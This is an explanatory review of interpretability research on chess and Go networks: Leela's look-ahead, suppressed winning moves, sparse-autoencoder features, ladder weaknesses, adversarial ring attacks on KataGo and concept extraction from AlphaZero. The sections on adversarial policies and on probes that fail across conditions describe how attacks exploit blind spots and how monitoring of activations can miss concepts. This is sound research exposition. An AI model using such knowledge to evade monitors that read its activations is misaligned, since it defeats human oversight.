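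Leela seems to use the fact that a rook, in particular, will be standing on h4, rather than just treating h4 as an important square, perhaps because it is close to the king. Some of its attention heads follow the moves of one type of piece, so that a "rook head" links squares a rook could travel between. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's destination, but only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

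They also found one attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's, where the policy head needs it. Blocking this single link did more damage than blocking that attention head's other 4,095 links combined.

Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would go. It scores each square y by combining that square's activations with those of the first move's destination t:

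score(y) = h(y)ᵀ M h(t) + c

Here h is a square's list of activations, and M and c are learned. The probe chose the correct square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters. The patching had already shown that the activations on that square affect the move, so this result is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a correlation alone would be.

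The result comes from a selected set of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, discarding those the weak network could solve, those Leela got wrong, and those where the opponent's reply was hard to foresee. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent replies on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects are weaker in the others. They call the finding an existence proof, which is about right. Leela looks ahead in some sharp positions, but nobody has measured how often it does so in ordinary ones.

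*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to longer lines. Patching showed effects from the fifth move in most groups of puzzles, and a probe could still predict the seventh move a little better than chance. Cruz also examined 609 positions where Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines.

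Cruz also found that probes could read the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice. The replies may affect the choice in a way that patching one square at a time misses, or the network may not use them. Cruz adds that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The difference may be one of degree for a network that processes each position in one pass through 15 layers, since patterns that reliably link a sacrifice to the checkmate two moves later do much of what a plan does.

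### Right moves that the last layers discard

A computation may affect a network's output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of puzzles in which Leela's middle layers arrive at the winning move and its last layers replace it with another. They read the intermediate moves with the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and sends a layer's activations straight to the policy head. These moves make sense as chess. In a tournament between layers, playing strength rose with depth, from a rating of 609 after the first layer to 2,268 for the full network.

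They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. They then repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Although the network played a different first move in these puzzles, it still represented the later moves of the winning line, and disturbing those representations still lowered the probability of the right first move.

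The right move was a check in 77% of the forgotten puzzles, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, but Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68%. When Sandmann and colleagues compared the positions after the two moves, Leela's own value head gave the right move the better chance of winning in 97% of cases.

The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is usually sensible but was wrong in these positions. To check, they measured how much weight each layer gave to human concepts such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favoured concepts associated with safer play. When they pushed the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

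This is stronger evidence than any probe provides that something like king safety influences the choice of move, at least in Leela. The recovery rate is weaker evidence about the cause of the forgetting. Nearly all the right moves are checks, captures or sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive play would favour them regardless of what had suppressed them. The explanation is still plausible, given the shift in the late layers and the consistent choice of quiet replacements.

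Forgotten puzzles show that a network can contain a correct plan that it doesn't carry out. An overseer who finds a plan in a system's activations therefore can't conclude that the system will follow it. Judging the system only by its outputs can also lead the overseer to underestimate what it is able to work out.

### The same move at different skill settings

Most of these studies also locate a concept in particular layers or heads, but the location may depend on conditions that the experimenter holds fixed. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), a preprint from September, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes a rating as one of its inputs, so it can play like a beginner or an expert without any change to its parameters.

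Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and recorded how much the policy head's score for a chosen move changed. The average of the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of each head's effect, gives the typical depth of the computation. For knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, this depth increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network as the rating input rose from 700 to 2500. The effect of one early head stayed about the same, while the combined effect of two later heads grew to 30% of the total.

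The evidence so far is limited. It comes from one author and mainly one size of network, and the network was built to copy people, including their mistakes. The depth also increased for blunders, by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer, so part of the shift is unrelated to skilful moves. But if the result holds up, a monitor fitted to one layer or head under one condition could fail to detect the same concept under another, even with the network's parameters unchanged.

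### Splitting the network into features

Decomposition starts from the network's activations, whereas every test so far starts from an idea that somebody already had, such as a bridge, a fork or a future move. A single activation is hard to interpret alone because it usually helps represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of entries from a large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and researchers hope that each feature represents one thing.

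*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) was an early attempt to interpret planning in Leela. The method compares a position from a good continuation with one from a worse continuation of the same game, and separates the features that the two share from those that differ. The features that differ should relate to plans. A few looked meaningful, including one that seemed to track the safety of pieces and another that seemed to track threats by a rook, but Poupart acknowledges cherry-picking these examples. Poupart also tested whether a probe could use the features to tell good continuations from bad ones. It scored between 0.54 and 0.58, where guessing would score about 0.5. The paper's text and its table of results are inconsistent about which group of features did better.

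Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed a whole Leela network. Each of its 15 layers has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a second part that processes each square separately. For both parts, they trained a sparse substitute that imitates the original. The substitute for the second part works in two steps:

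z = Top-K(W₁x + b₁)
ŷ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the input for one square. The first step computes 16,384 features, keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step adds up their directions to approximate the original output. With two parts per layer, the whole network has about 490,000 features. In the worst layers, the substitutes may leave up to 40% of the variation in the original outputs unexplained.

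To name a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active, guessed what those squares had in common and wrote the guess as a rule a computer could check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares where the feature is active.

| Proposed meaning of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
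| An opponent's knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| An own pawn can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The queens can be exchanged here | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| The opponent's queen threatens mate in one here | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| This square has the same colour as the own king's square | 100% | 8.6% |

The simple features fit their rules very well, and the tactical ones fit less well. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to splitting, in which the network divides one human concept among several narrower features. That may be right, but a feature that is active for only a tenth of mate threats, and has a third of its activations on other squares, could also stand for something different that overlaps with mate threats. Even when a feature roughly matches a human concept, a rule written in human terms can't show what the rest of its activity represents.

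Three chess players also rated features from 1 to 5 for how consistent the active squares looked. Features from the second part of each layer averaged 4.15 and attention features averaged 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons. The decomposition produces units that people find easier to read. However, the players gave the features only 2.25 and 2.54 for complexity, so much of what they could read was fairly simple.

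Because each feature is a direction, researchers can also add it, remove it or copy it to another square. Lin and colleagues copied one in a position where White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela originally gave that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. The feature they copied marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. When they copied its activity onto h7, as though the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%. This is strong evidence that they interpreted the feature correctly, because a chess player would also be less likely to take a defended pawn with the queen.

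They also found that a white pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, lowers the probability Leela gives the winning move. Removing the pawn from the board raised that probability to 91.7%, and removing only the feature for the pawn raised it to 90.6%. The close match confirms that the feature represents the pawn. Lin and colleagues also argue that the pawn makes the network overrate its defensive position and play too cautiously. That argument rests on a longer chain of smaller effects in one position, although it agrees with the preference for safe play that Sandmann and colleagues found in another Leela network by a different method.

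Lin and colleagues publish rules and scores for 21 of about 490,000 features. They describe the list as incomplete and don't estimate what share of the rest people could interpret, saying only that some remain difficult. They suggest that the difficulty may come from errors in the substitute layers, concepts that a single direction can't capture, something opaque in the network itself, or the limits of what people can recognise on a chessboard. Only a feature that is hard to interpret because of those human limits would be a good candidate for a machine-only concept. Removing an unnamed feature can show whether it affects Leela's moves, but not why it is hard to interpret.

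## Where human concepts do not fit superhuman networks

Some of the strongest Go programs learned beginners' concepts late or badly, although everything needed to compute them is visible on the board. These programs therefore don't simply have all the concepts human players have plus some of their own, which in the notation of Schut and colleagues would put H almost entirely inside M.

### Ladders

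In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all of them. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

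A ladder is a chain of ataris:

1. White puts a black stone in atari.
2. Black extends to the last liberty, and the enlarged group now has two liberties.
3. White occupies one of them, which puts the group in atari again.
4. Black extends again, and the same steps repeat further along the diagonal.

In a ladder, the stones zigzag across the board. If they reach the edge, Black runs out of liberties and loses the whole group, but Black usually escapes if they run into another black stone first. A single stone in the opposite corner can therefore decide the fight. Players can work out the result by following the diagonal, because every step is the same. According to Facebook AI (2019), human Go players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead, and people learn the ladder pattern quickly.

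AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go entirely by playing itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe what it learned over three days of training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After three hours, it chased captures greedily, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and claiming territory. It learned openings, tactics, endgames and the value of the initiative, but it understood ladders only much later in training, which surprised its designers.

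AlphaGo Zero also became stronger by departing from human play. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, but later preferred variations nobody had known. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

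Facebook's ELF OpenGo shows that a program can play Go very well even if it handles ladders poorly. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) closely followed AlphaZero's method and found that the network learned ladder moves slowly and never fully mastered them. An earlier prototype had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly in some of those games, which Tian and colleagues attributed to weaknesses such as ladders, but the professionals couldn't keep their advantage. The final network was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

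The network's design probably explains this. A person can repeat one simple rule until the ladder ends, but a network has a fixed number of blocks and can't repeat a step indefinitely. In the usual design, each block carries information at most two points across the board, so information about a stone on one edge takes about nine blocks to reach the opposite edge. Facebook AI suspects that the program learns each length of ladder separately, by brute force, rather than generalising from single examples as people do.

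Wu, the designer of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, avoided the problem by giving the network information about ladders directly. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes the network's input, which includes 18 grids describing the points of the board. Three of them mark stones that a ladder can capture, now and on each of the two previous turns, and a fourth marks moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. Ordinary code computes these four grids before the network processes the position. When Wu removed all such Go-specific features, along with two small rules about passing, the network needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The experiment doesn't isolate the contribution of the ladder features. Because KataGo's network receives ladder information as input, a high probe score for ladders would reveal little about what it learned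 from self-play.

### Probing for the words that players use

Many Go concepts, such as influence, good shape and sente (having the initiative), have no formula, and nobody has written a program that reliably detects them. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used written comments to label positions instead. They collected 9,524 full-size games that volunteer reviewers had annotated for other players, with 458,182 comments. For each of the 30 most common Go terms, they trained linear probes to predict from a layer's activations whether the comment on a position contained the term.

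The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment has the word above a random position whose comment lacks it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Tomlin and colleagues probed ELF OpenGo and a weaker network that they had trained to imitate human players:

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
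| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | Long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Sente | Initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | Quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Up | Towards the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |

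The words at the bottom of the table are not necessarily concepts that ELF OpenGo lacks. Words like "up" and "force" have everyday meanings, and reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see. Some ordinary words also score well, presumably because they accompany certain board situations; "opponents" reached 0.89 in ELF OpenGo, above "ko".

For most terms, ELF OpenGo's activations predict human commentary slightly better than those of a network trained to imitate human players, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.97. If self-play had led ELF OpenGo away from human concepts, its activations should predict the commentary less well. The networks also differ in strength and input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that the low scores are mainly due to the comments.

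Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules for four patterns: walls, cuts, eyes and ladders. Probes predicted these far better than they predicted the words, with an average score of 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, but ladders scored clearly lowest in both networks. The ladder rule only marks moves that would start or continue a ladder, regardless of who would win it. The result therefore fits the slow learning of ladders, but it doesn't show how well the network predicts their outcome.

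### Groups that form a ring

The clearest case of a beginner's concept causing trouble for a superhuman program is a group of stones that closes into a ring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this weakness in the Go program KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, but it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

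The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value head typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when it used 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. It still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

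The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from its games and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other strong programs, including ELF OpenGo.

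KataGo responds to the closing of a ring of stones, but it seems to lack a reliable way of judging whether the ring can survive. Wang and colleagues compared positions where the ring is closed with nearly identical ones where it is broken. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few of the network's channels (grids of activations) differed sharply. This result complicates the conclusion of Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, that Go programs like KataGo fail to represent cyclic shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily.

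KataGo's developer has suggested that the network judges a group's safety by a local calculation that fails on larger groups. Suppose, for example, that each stone adds its own liberties to a running count from the stone before it. The count would stop at the end of a line of stones, but it could keep going around a ring and include the same liberties more than once, making the group look safer than it is. This is only an illustration, because Wang and colleagues located the channels involved but didn't work out what they compute.

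### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But after further training against the updated KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs, each time training a new adversary against the repaired program. The win rates below are for programs that used 65,536 simulations per move:

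| Repair | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| More training from ring positions (KataGo's network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training the program and its attacker | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's usual type of network | 78% |

After nine rounds, the program reliably beat every attacker it had trained against. The final adversary, which needed 26% as much computing power as the program, used a ring with a small group inside it. People see this as the same trick and find it no harder to defend against than the others. The program had learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning what they had in common. This is better evidence of a missing concept than any single lost game, because a program that had the concept would treat these variations alike.

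The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that a large and varied enough set of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to test whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. A transformer can connect distant points directly. Theirs reached roughly the level of top professionals through self-play, but it misjudged rings too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot. The opponent doesn't exploit the mistake, so the network never learns to correct it. Their experiments don't test this directly, because all the programs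 they repaired had learned from self-play.

In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed ELF OpenGo's ladder mistakes and the attacks on KataGo as known flaws in such programs. It cites earlier work for both, so it doesn't show how the newest versions of KataGo would perform.

### Concepts that fade in a chess transformer

A network can also represent a human concept in its early layers and lose it in later ones. McGrath and colleagues saw some of this in AlphaZero, where probe scores for threats and material fell in the late layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a steep decline in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Its designers trained it on a chess engine's evaluations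 rather than by self-play, so it formed any concepts it has by learning to match those evaluations.

Lomasov and colleagues probed 4 of the network's 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, where pawns support a knight deep in enemy territory. Accuracy reached about 85% for some concepts in layers 2 and 5, but dropped to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Guessing would give 50% on balanced examples. They conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do, while the deeper layers, which produce the strong play, drift towards "alien representations".

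The decline is real, but there are at least two other explanations for it. The first is that the network uses the information and then discards it. The network receives a position and a candidate move as a sequence of 79 symbols, and two of the three probes use only the activations for the last symbol, from which the network calculates the move's score. By layer 15, these activations may contain little beyond what the score requires. A network that used knight outposts exactly as a grandmaster does could therefore show the same decline.

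The second possibility is that the deeper layers still encode the concept, but in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. The third probe could in principle have tested this, since it takes all 79 symbols as input and isn't linear. But on standard chess it scored 57% to 67%, while an ordinary linear probe scored 71% to 82%. The third probe could have matched the linear one by ignoring every symbol but the last. Its low scores therefore show that it was hard to fit, perhaps because there were too few examples, but not whether the information was gone.

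Lomasov and colleagues don't report the raw-input and untrained-network controls that McGrath and colleagues used, so the high accuracy in layer 2 may partly mean that the concepts are easy to read from the board itself.

Results from Go also make it doubtful that human concepts generally belong to early layers. Tomlin and colleagues found simple board patterns in the early layers, but terms from human commentary were easiest to read from the middle and later layers, becoming harder to read only near the end. The layer where a concept is easiest to read seems to depend on how much calculation the concept requires.

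To show that the deeper layers contain concepts unfamiliar to humans, researchers would have to find out what replaces the human concept. They could examine positions where the late-layer probe disagrees with the human label, as McGrath and colleagues did when they found that AlphaZero's evaluation accounted for imminent queen captures. The network would probably have a refined version of the concept if the disagreements made sense in chess terms, whereas if they looked random, the information would more likely be gone or unreadable.

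Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the concepts carry over to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so that memorised openings are of no use. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of the most successful probe, a sparse linear one:

| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard chess, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
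|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advances | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Kingside pawn advances | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

The paper's abstract reports a 10–20% drop from standard chess to Chess960, but its results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across the three probes. With 40 positions per concept, the smallest could easily be due to chance.

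Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. That may be partly true, because the network plays much worse at Chess960, closer to amateur level. But flaws in the probes could also explain some of the drop. A probe fitted to standard positions can rely on where pieces usually stand when a concept is present, which no longer works when the pieces start elsewhere. Probes trained only on Chess960 avoid this problem, but each had only about 32 positive examples, which is very few for fitting a probe to a layer's 1,024 activations.

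### What playing strength shows about concepts

A program's rating is an average over the games it usually plays, so a missing concept may barely affect it. If a flaw turns one win in every thousand games into a loss, the program's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent falls from 0.500 to 0.499. That is a difference of about 0.7 Elo points, too small to detect in an ordinary match. The effect may be even smaller in self-play, where both sides have the same flaw and neither exploits it.

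The Elo scale also uses one number to predict how a player will do against everyone. By the usual formula, the adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would make it about 620 points stronger, yet amateurs who would lose badly to KataGo can beat the adversary. An opponent who looks for concepts that a network lacks can therefore get results that no rating would predict.

A system's strength at a game is therefore poor evidence that it has any particular human concept, even one that every beginner knows. Anyone who uses such a concept to instruct a system would need to test separately whether the system has it. The tests would need to include unusual cases, because the repairs to KataGo worked on familiar rings and failed on new ones.

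A missing human concept does not mean that the system has a better one in its place. KataGo's judgement of rings is wrong, whereas AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences may well have improved on human play. Both depart from human knowledge, and we can tell them apart only by their effect on results. Anyone searching for machine-only concepts therefore has to show both that people don't already know a concept and that it helps a player choose better moves.

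## How new concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues could fit a probe to king safety because a formula for it already existed. Schut and colleagues were looking for concepts that had no formulas or labels, so they used the choices made by AlphaZero's tree search instead. When the search chooses one line of play over another, there is usually a reason, and a vector that scores the chosen line higher at every step may represent that reason. Many vectors do this by chance, and much of the method consists of filtering them out.

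The method has five steps:

1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves.
2. Run the tree search on each position and pair the line it chooses with lines it rejects.
3. Find the sparsest vector that scores the chosen line higher at every step.
4. Keep the vector only if the positions it picks out can teach a weaker version of AlphaZero.
5. Keep it only if activations from AlphaZero's games account for it better than activations from human games do.

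### Chosen and rejected lines

First, Schut and colleagues went through AlphaZero's games and compared the top-ranked moves from the policy heads of the two versions. Their preprint reports 3,974 positions where the heads ranked different moves highest. The stronger version's move in these positions probably reflects something AlphaZero learned late in training, and concepts learned late are more likely to be complex.

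Two networks can also disagree for no good reason, as AlphaZero's separate training runs did over the Ruy Lopez. The second step removes some of these cases.

The chosen line is the sequence of positions that follows when each side plays the move the search rates best. A rejected line is another path through the same search tree, with a lower value or fewer visits. If two lines have similar values and visit counts, Schut and colleagues ignore the pair, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. In the remaining pairs, the chosen line might increase something desirable, such as the activity of the player's pieces, or avoid something undesirable, such as losing a piece.

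A post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, groups the method with other work that finds directions by comparing contrasting pairs of inputs. It also mentions an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that such methods should scale to superhuman systems. They are attractive because no person has to supply the labels, but people still have to decide which pairs to compare. Poupart, who used similar pairs to study Leela, points out that the effect of this choice still has to be measured. For example, it isn't clear how deep the lines of play should go or how many positions the two lines may share.

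### Finding the vector

The network processes every position in both lines. Let z⁺(t) be a layer's activations for the position at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻(t) the activations at the same step of the rejected line. Schut and colleagues then look for the vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ = Σ|v(i)|
such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t up to T

The first line adds up the sizes of all the weights. As in the sparse probes, minimising this sum pushes most weights to exactly zero. Schut and colleagues do this because their definition says a concept should contain nothing irrelevant. The second line requires the chosen sequence of moves to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. If a concept concerns only the player who moves first in the sequence, they apply the inequality at every second step.

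They also add rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later steps, but no later than five steps before its end. Each rejected line adds its own inequalities. The preprint uses lines of depth 5 and 10. At depth 10, rejected lines can branch off at steps 0 to 5, so one rejected line per step gives at most 6 × 10 = 60 inequalities.

There are very few inequalities for a layer with 16,384 activations, so many vectors satisfy them all. The method chooses among these vectors by preferring small weights. Such problems have at least one optimal solution with no more non-zero weights than inequalities, so a candidate concept may depend on 60 activations or fewer.

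The best solution to the problem as printed is a vector of zeros, which represents nothing. If every weight is zero, both lines always score zero, all the inequalities hold, and the sum of the weights is as small as it can be. The equations in the article and the preprint don't exclude this solution, and the preprint names only a standard solver from the software package cvxpy. Schut and colleagues obtained usable vectors, so their code presumably contained a condition that excluded it.

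The usual remedy is a margin, which requires the chosen line to win by at least a fixed amount:

v · (z⁺(t) − z⁻(t)) ≥ 1

The margin must be positive to rule out the zero vector, but the choice of 1 is arbitrary. Doubling every weight doubles the difference in score, so a different positive margin would change the vector's length but not its direction.

### An example with three activations

Suppose a layer has three activations and each line has two steps. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (1, 0, −2) at the first step and (0.5, 0.25, −1) at the second. The chosen line must score at least 1 higher than the rejected line at both steps.

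| Vector | Lead at step 1 | Lead at step 2 | Meets the margin | Sum of weight sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 1 | no | 4 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| (0, 0, −1) | 2 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The solution is (0, 0, −1), whose weights have absolute values that sum to 1. A smaller sum can't produce a lead of 1, because the largest difference at the second step has size 1.

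The concept is "keep the third activation low". If that activation measured how exposed the player's king is, the concept would mean keeping the king covered. But the calculation only identifies the activation. To find out what it measures, someone would have to compare positions where it is high with positions where it is low.

The vector (2, 0, 0) also meets the margin, but it explains the choice differently: the chosen line raises the first activation. The method rejects this vector only because its weights are larger, and the size of the weights depends on the scale of the activations. A second network could have a third activation one third as large and a next layer that multiplies it by three. It would play exactly the same moves, but the differences would be (1, 0, −0.67) and (0.5, 0.25, −0.33), and relying on the third activation would take a weight of −3. The solution would then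 switch to (2, 0, 0), so the method would report a different concept even though the two networks play identically.

A vector found from a single pair of lines is only a guess about why AlphaZero preferred one of them. Adding more rejected lines helps because an explanation that fits one pair by chance is less likely to fit several. Schut and colleagues add them partly to reduce noise and to avoid vectors that mix several concepts. They also expect many of the vectors to represent concepts people already know, or to apply to just one position. Poupart had a similar problem with Leela, where some features fitted particular lines so closely that they worked like entries in a look-up table.

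Even for a "dynamic" concept, the vector scores one position at a time. The sequence matters only because the chosen line has to score higher at every step. A concept that consists of a change, such as a car's acceleration, can be captured this way only if the network has already computed the change from the seven earlier positions in its input.

### Testing the method on known concepts

Before looking for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tested the method on known ones. For a concept visible in a single position, they can replace the comparison of lines with a simpler requirement, v · z ≥ 0, for each position known to contain the concept. The solver then looks for the sparsest vector that meets all these requirements. This vector should also satisfy the corresponding inequalities in other positions with the same concept. A random vector would satisfy any one comparison about half the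 time.

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also includes a test called concept amplification, which changes the activations instead of only reading them. In its simplest form, it replaces a layer's activations z with

z′ = z + αv

where α sets the strength of the push, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the vector represents a strategic theme, the policy head should give more probability to moves that fit the theme. Like the interventions on Leela, this is a stricter test than scoring positions.

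The journal article describes the vectors found for known concepts as high-quality and says that the method needs little data to find them. This is good evidence that the solver can recover a concept when people have already grouped the positions that share it. The search for new concepts starts without such a grouping. It has only a preference between lines, and nobody knows in advance whether the reason for that preference applies in any other position. Amplification is also harder to interpret for a new concept, because the experimenter can see that the move changes but has no label for checking whether it changed in the right way.

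### Teaching the concept to a weaker network

The next filter therefore tests whether a vector picks out positions that have something useful in common. Schut and colleagues run AlphaZero's search on many positions and keep those where, at every step, the chosen line scores at least as high on the vector as a rejected one. These positions are the concept's prototypes.

In one prototype, White has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and relieves the pressure on Black's king, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept very roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

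The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, which already knows some chess but should not know the concept. To choose one, Schut and colleagues measure how often its policy head agrees with the fully trained teacher's about the best move:

overlap = (number of prototypes with the same top move) / (number of prototypes)

The student is the latest checkpoint whose overlap with the teacher is below 0.2. With 50 prototypes, for example, the two would agree on at most nine.

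They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set, then train the student to copy the teacher's move probabilities on the training set. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single position it is

KL = Σ π_t(a) log[π_t(a) / π_s(a)]

where π_t(a) and π_s(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give move a. The loss is zero when the two agree completely. After training, Schut and colleagues measure the overlap again on the test set, which the student has not seen.

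For comparison, a second student learns from positions drawn at random from AlphaZero's games, since any lesson from a much stronger player is likely to help. Both students are tested on the concept's prototypes and on random positions. In the article's plotted examples, where the students start from the checkpoint at 16,000 steps, the student trained on prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than the one trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

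The comparison with self-play makes the lesson look more efficient than it is, because the student copies finished answers, while AlphaZero had to discover them. The second student is a fairer comparison because it copies the same teacher.

But the student trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions, so the prototypes are better training material in general, perhaps because their best moves are clearer or because the positions are more varied. This could explain part of the improvement on unseen prototypes without a shared concept. A stricter control would train a student on one concept's prototypes and test it on another's. If the student improved much more on the concept it was trained on, general chess strength could not explain the difference.

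How long the student network has trained also matters. The 16,000-step checkpoint that Kramnik studied still evaluated material poorly. A network that weak will disagree with AlphaZero about many positions, whatever concept they involve. An overlap below 0.2 shows that the student usually doesn't choose AlphaZero's moves, but not that one missing concept is the reason.

### What the teachability filter throws away

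This step removes 97.6% of the candidates. The article attributes the removals to the rule for choosing a student, which selects the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2, so the figure is not a count of concepts that students tried and failed to learn. A candidate could fail the rule because no suitable checkpoint has a low enough overlap, which would suggest that its moves are easy or that AlphaZero learned them early. We therefore can't tell from the figure how many candidates were too hard to learn, too easy, or just noise.

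The filter removes vectors from which nothing can be learned, which would be no use to a grandmaster. It also removes vectors that fit one pair of lines by accident, since their prototypes would have little in common.

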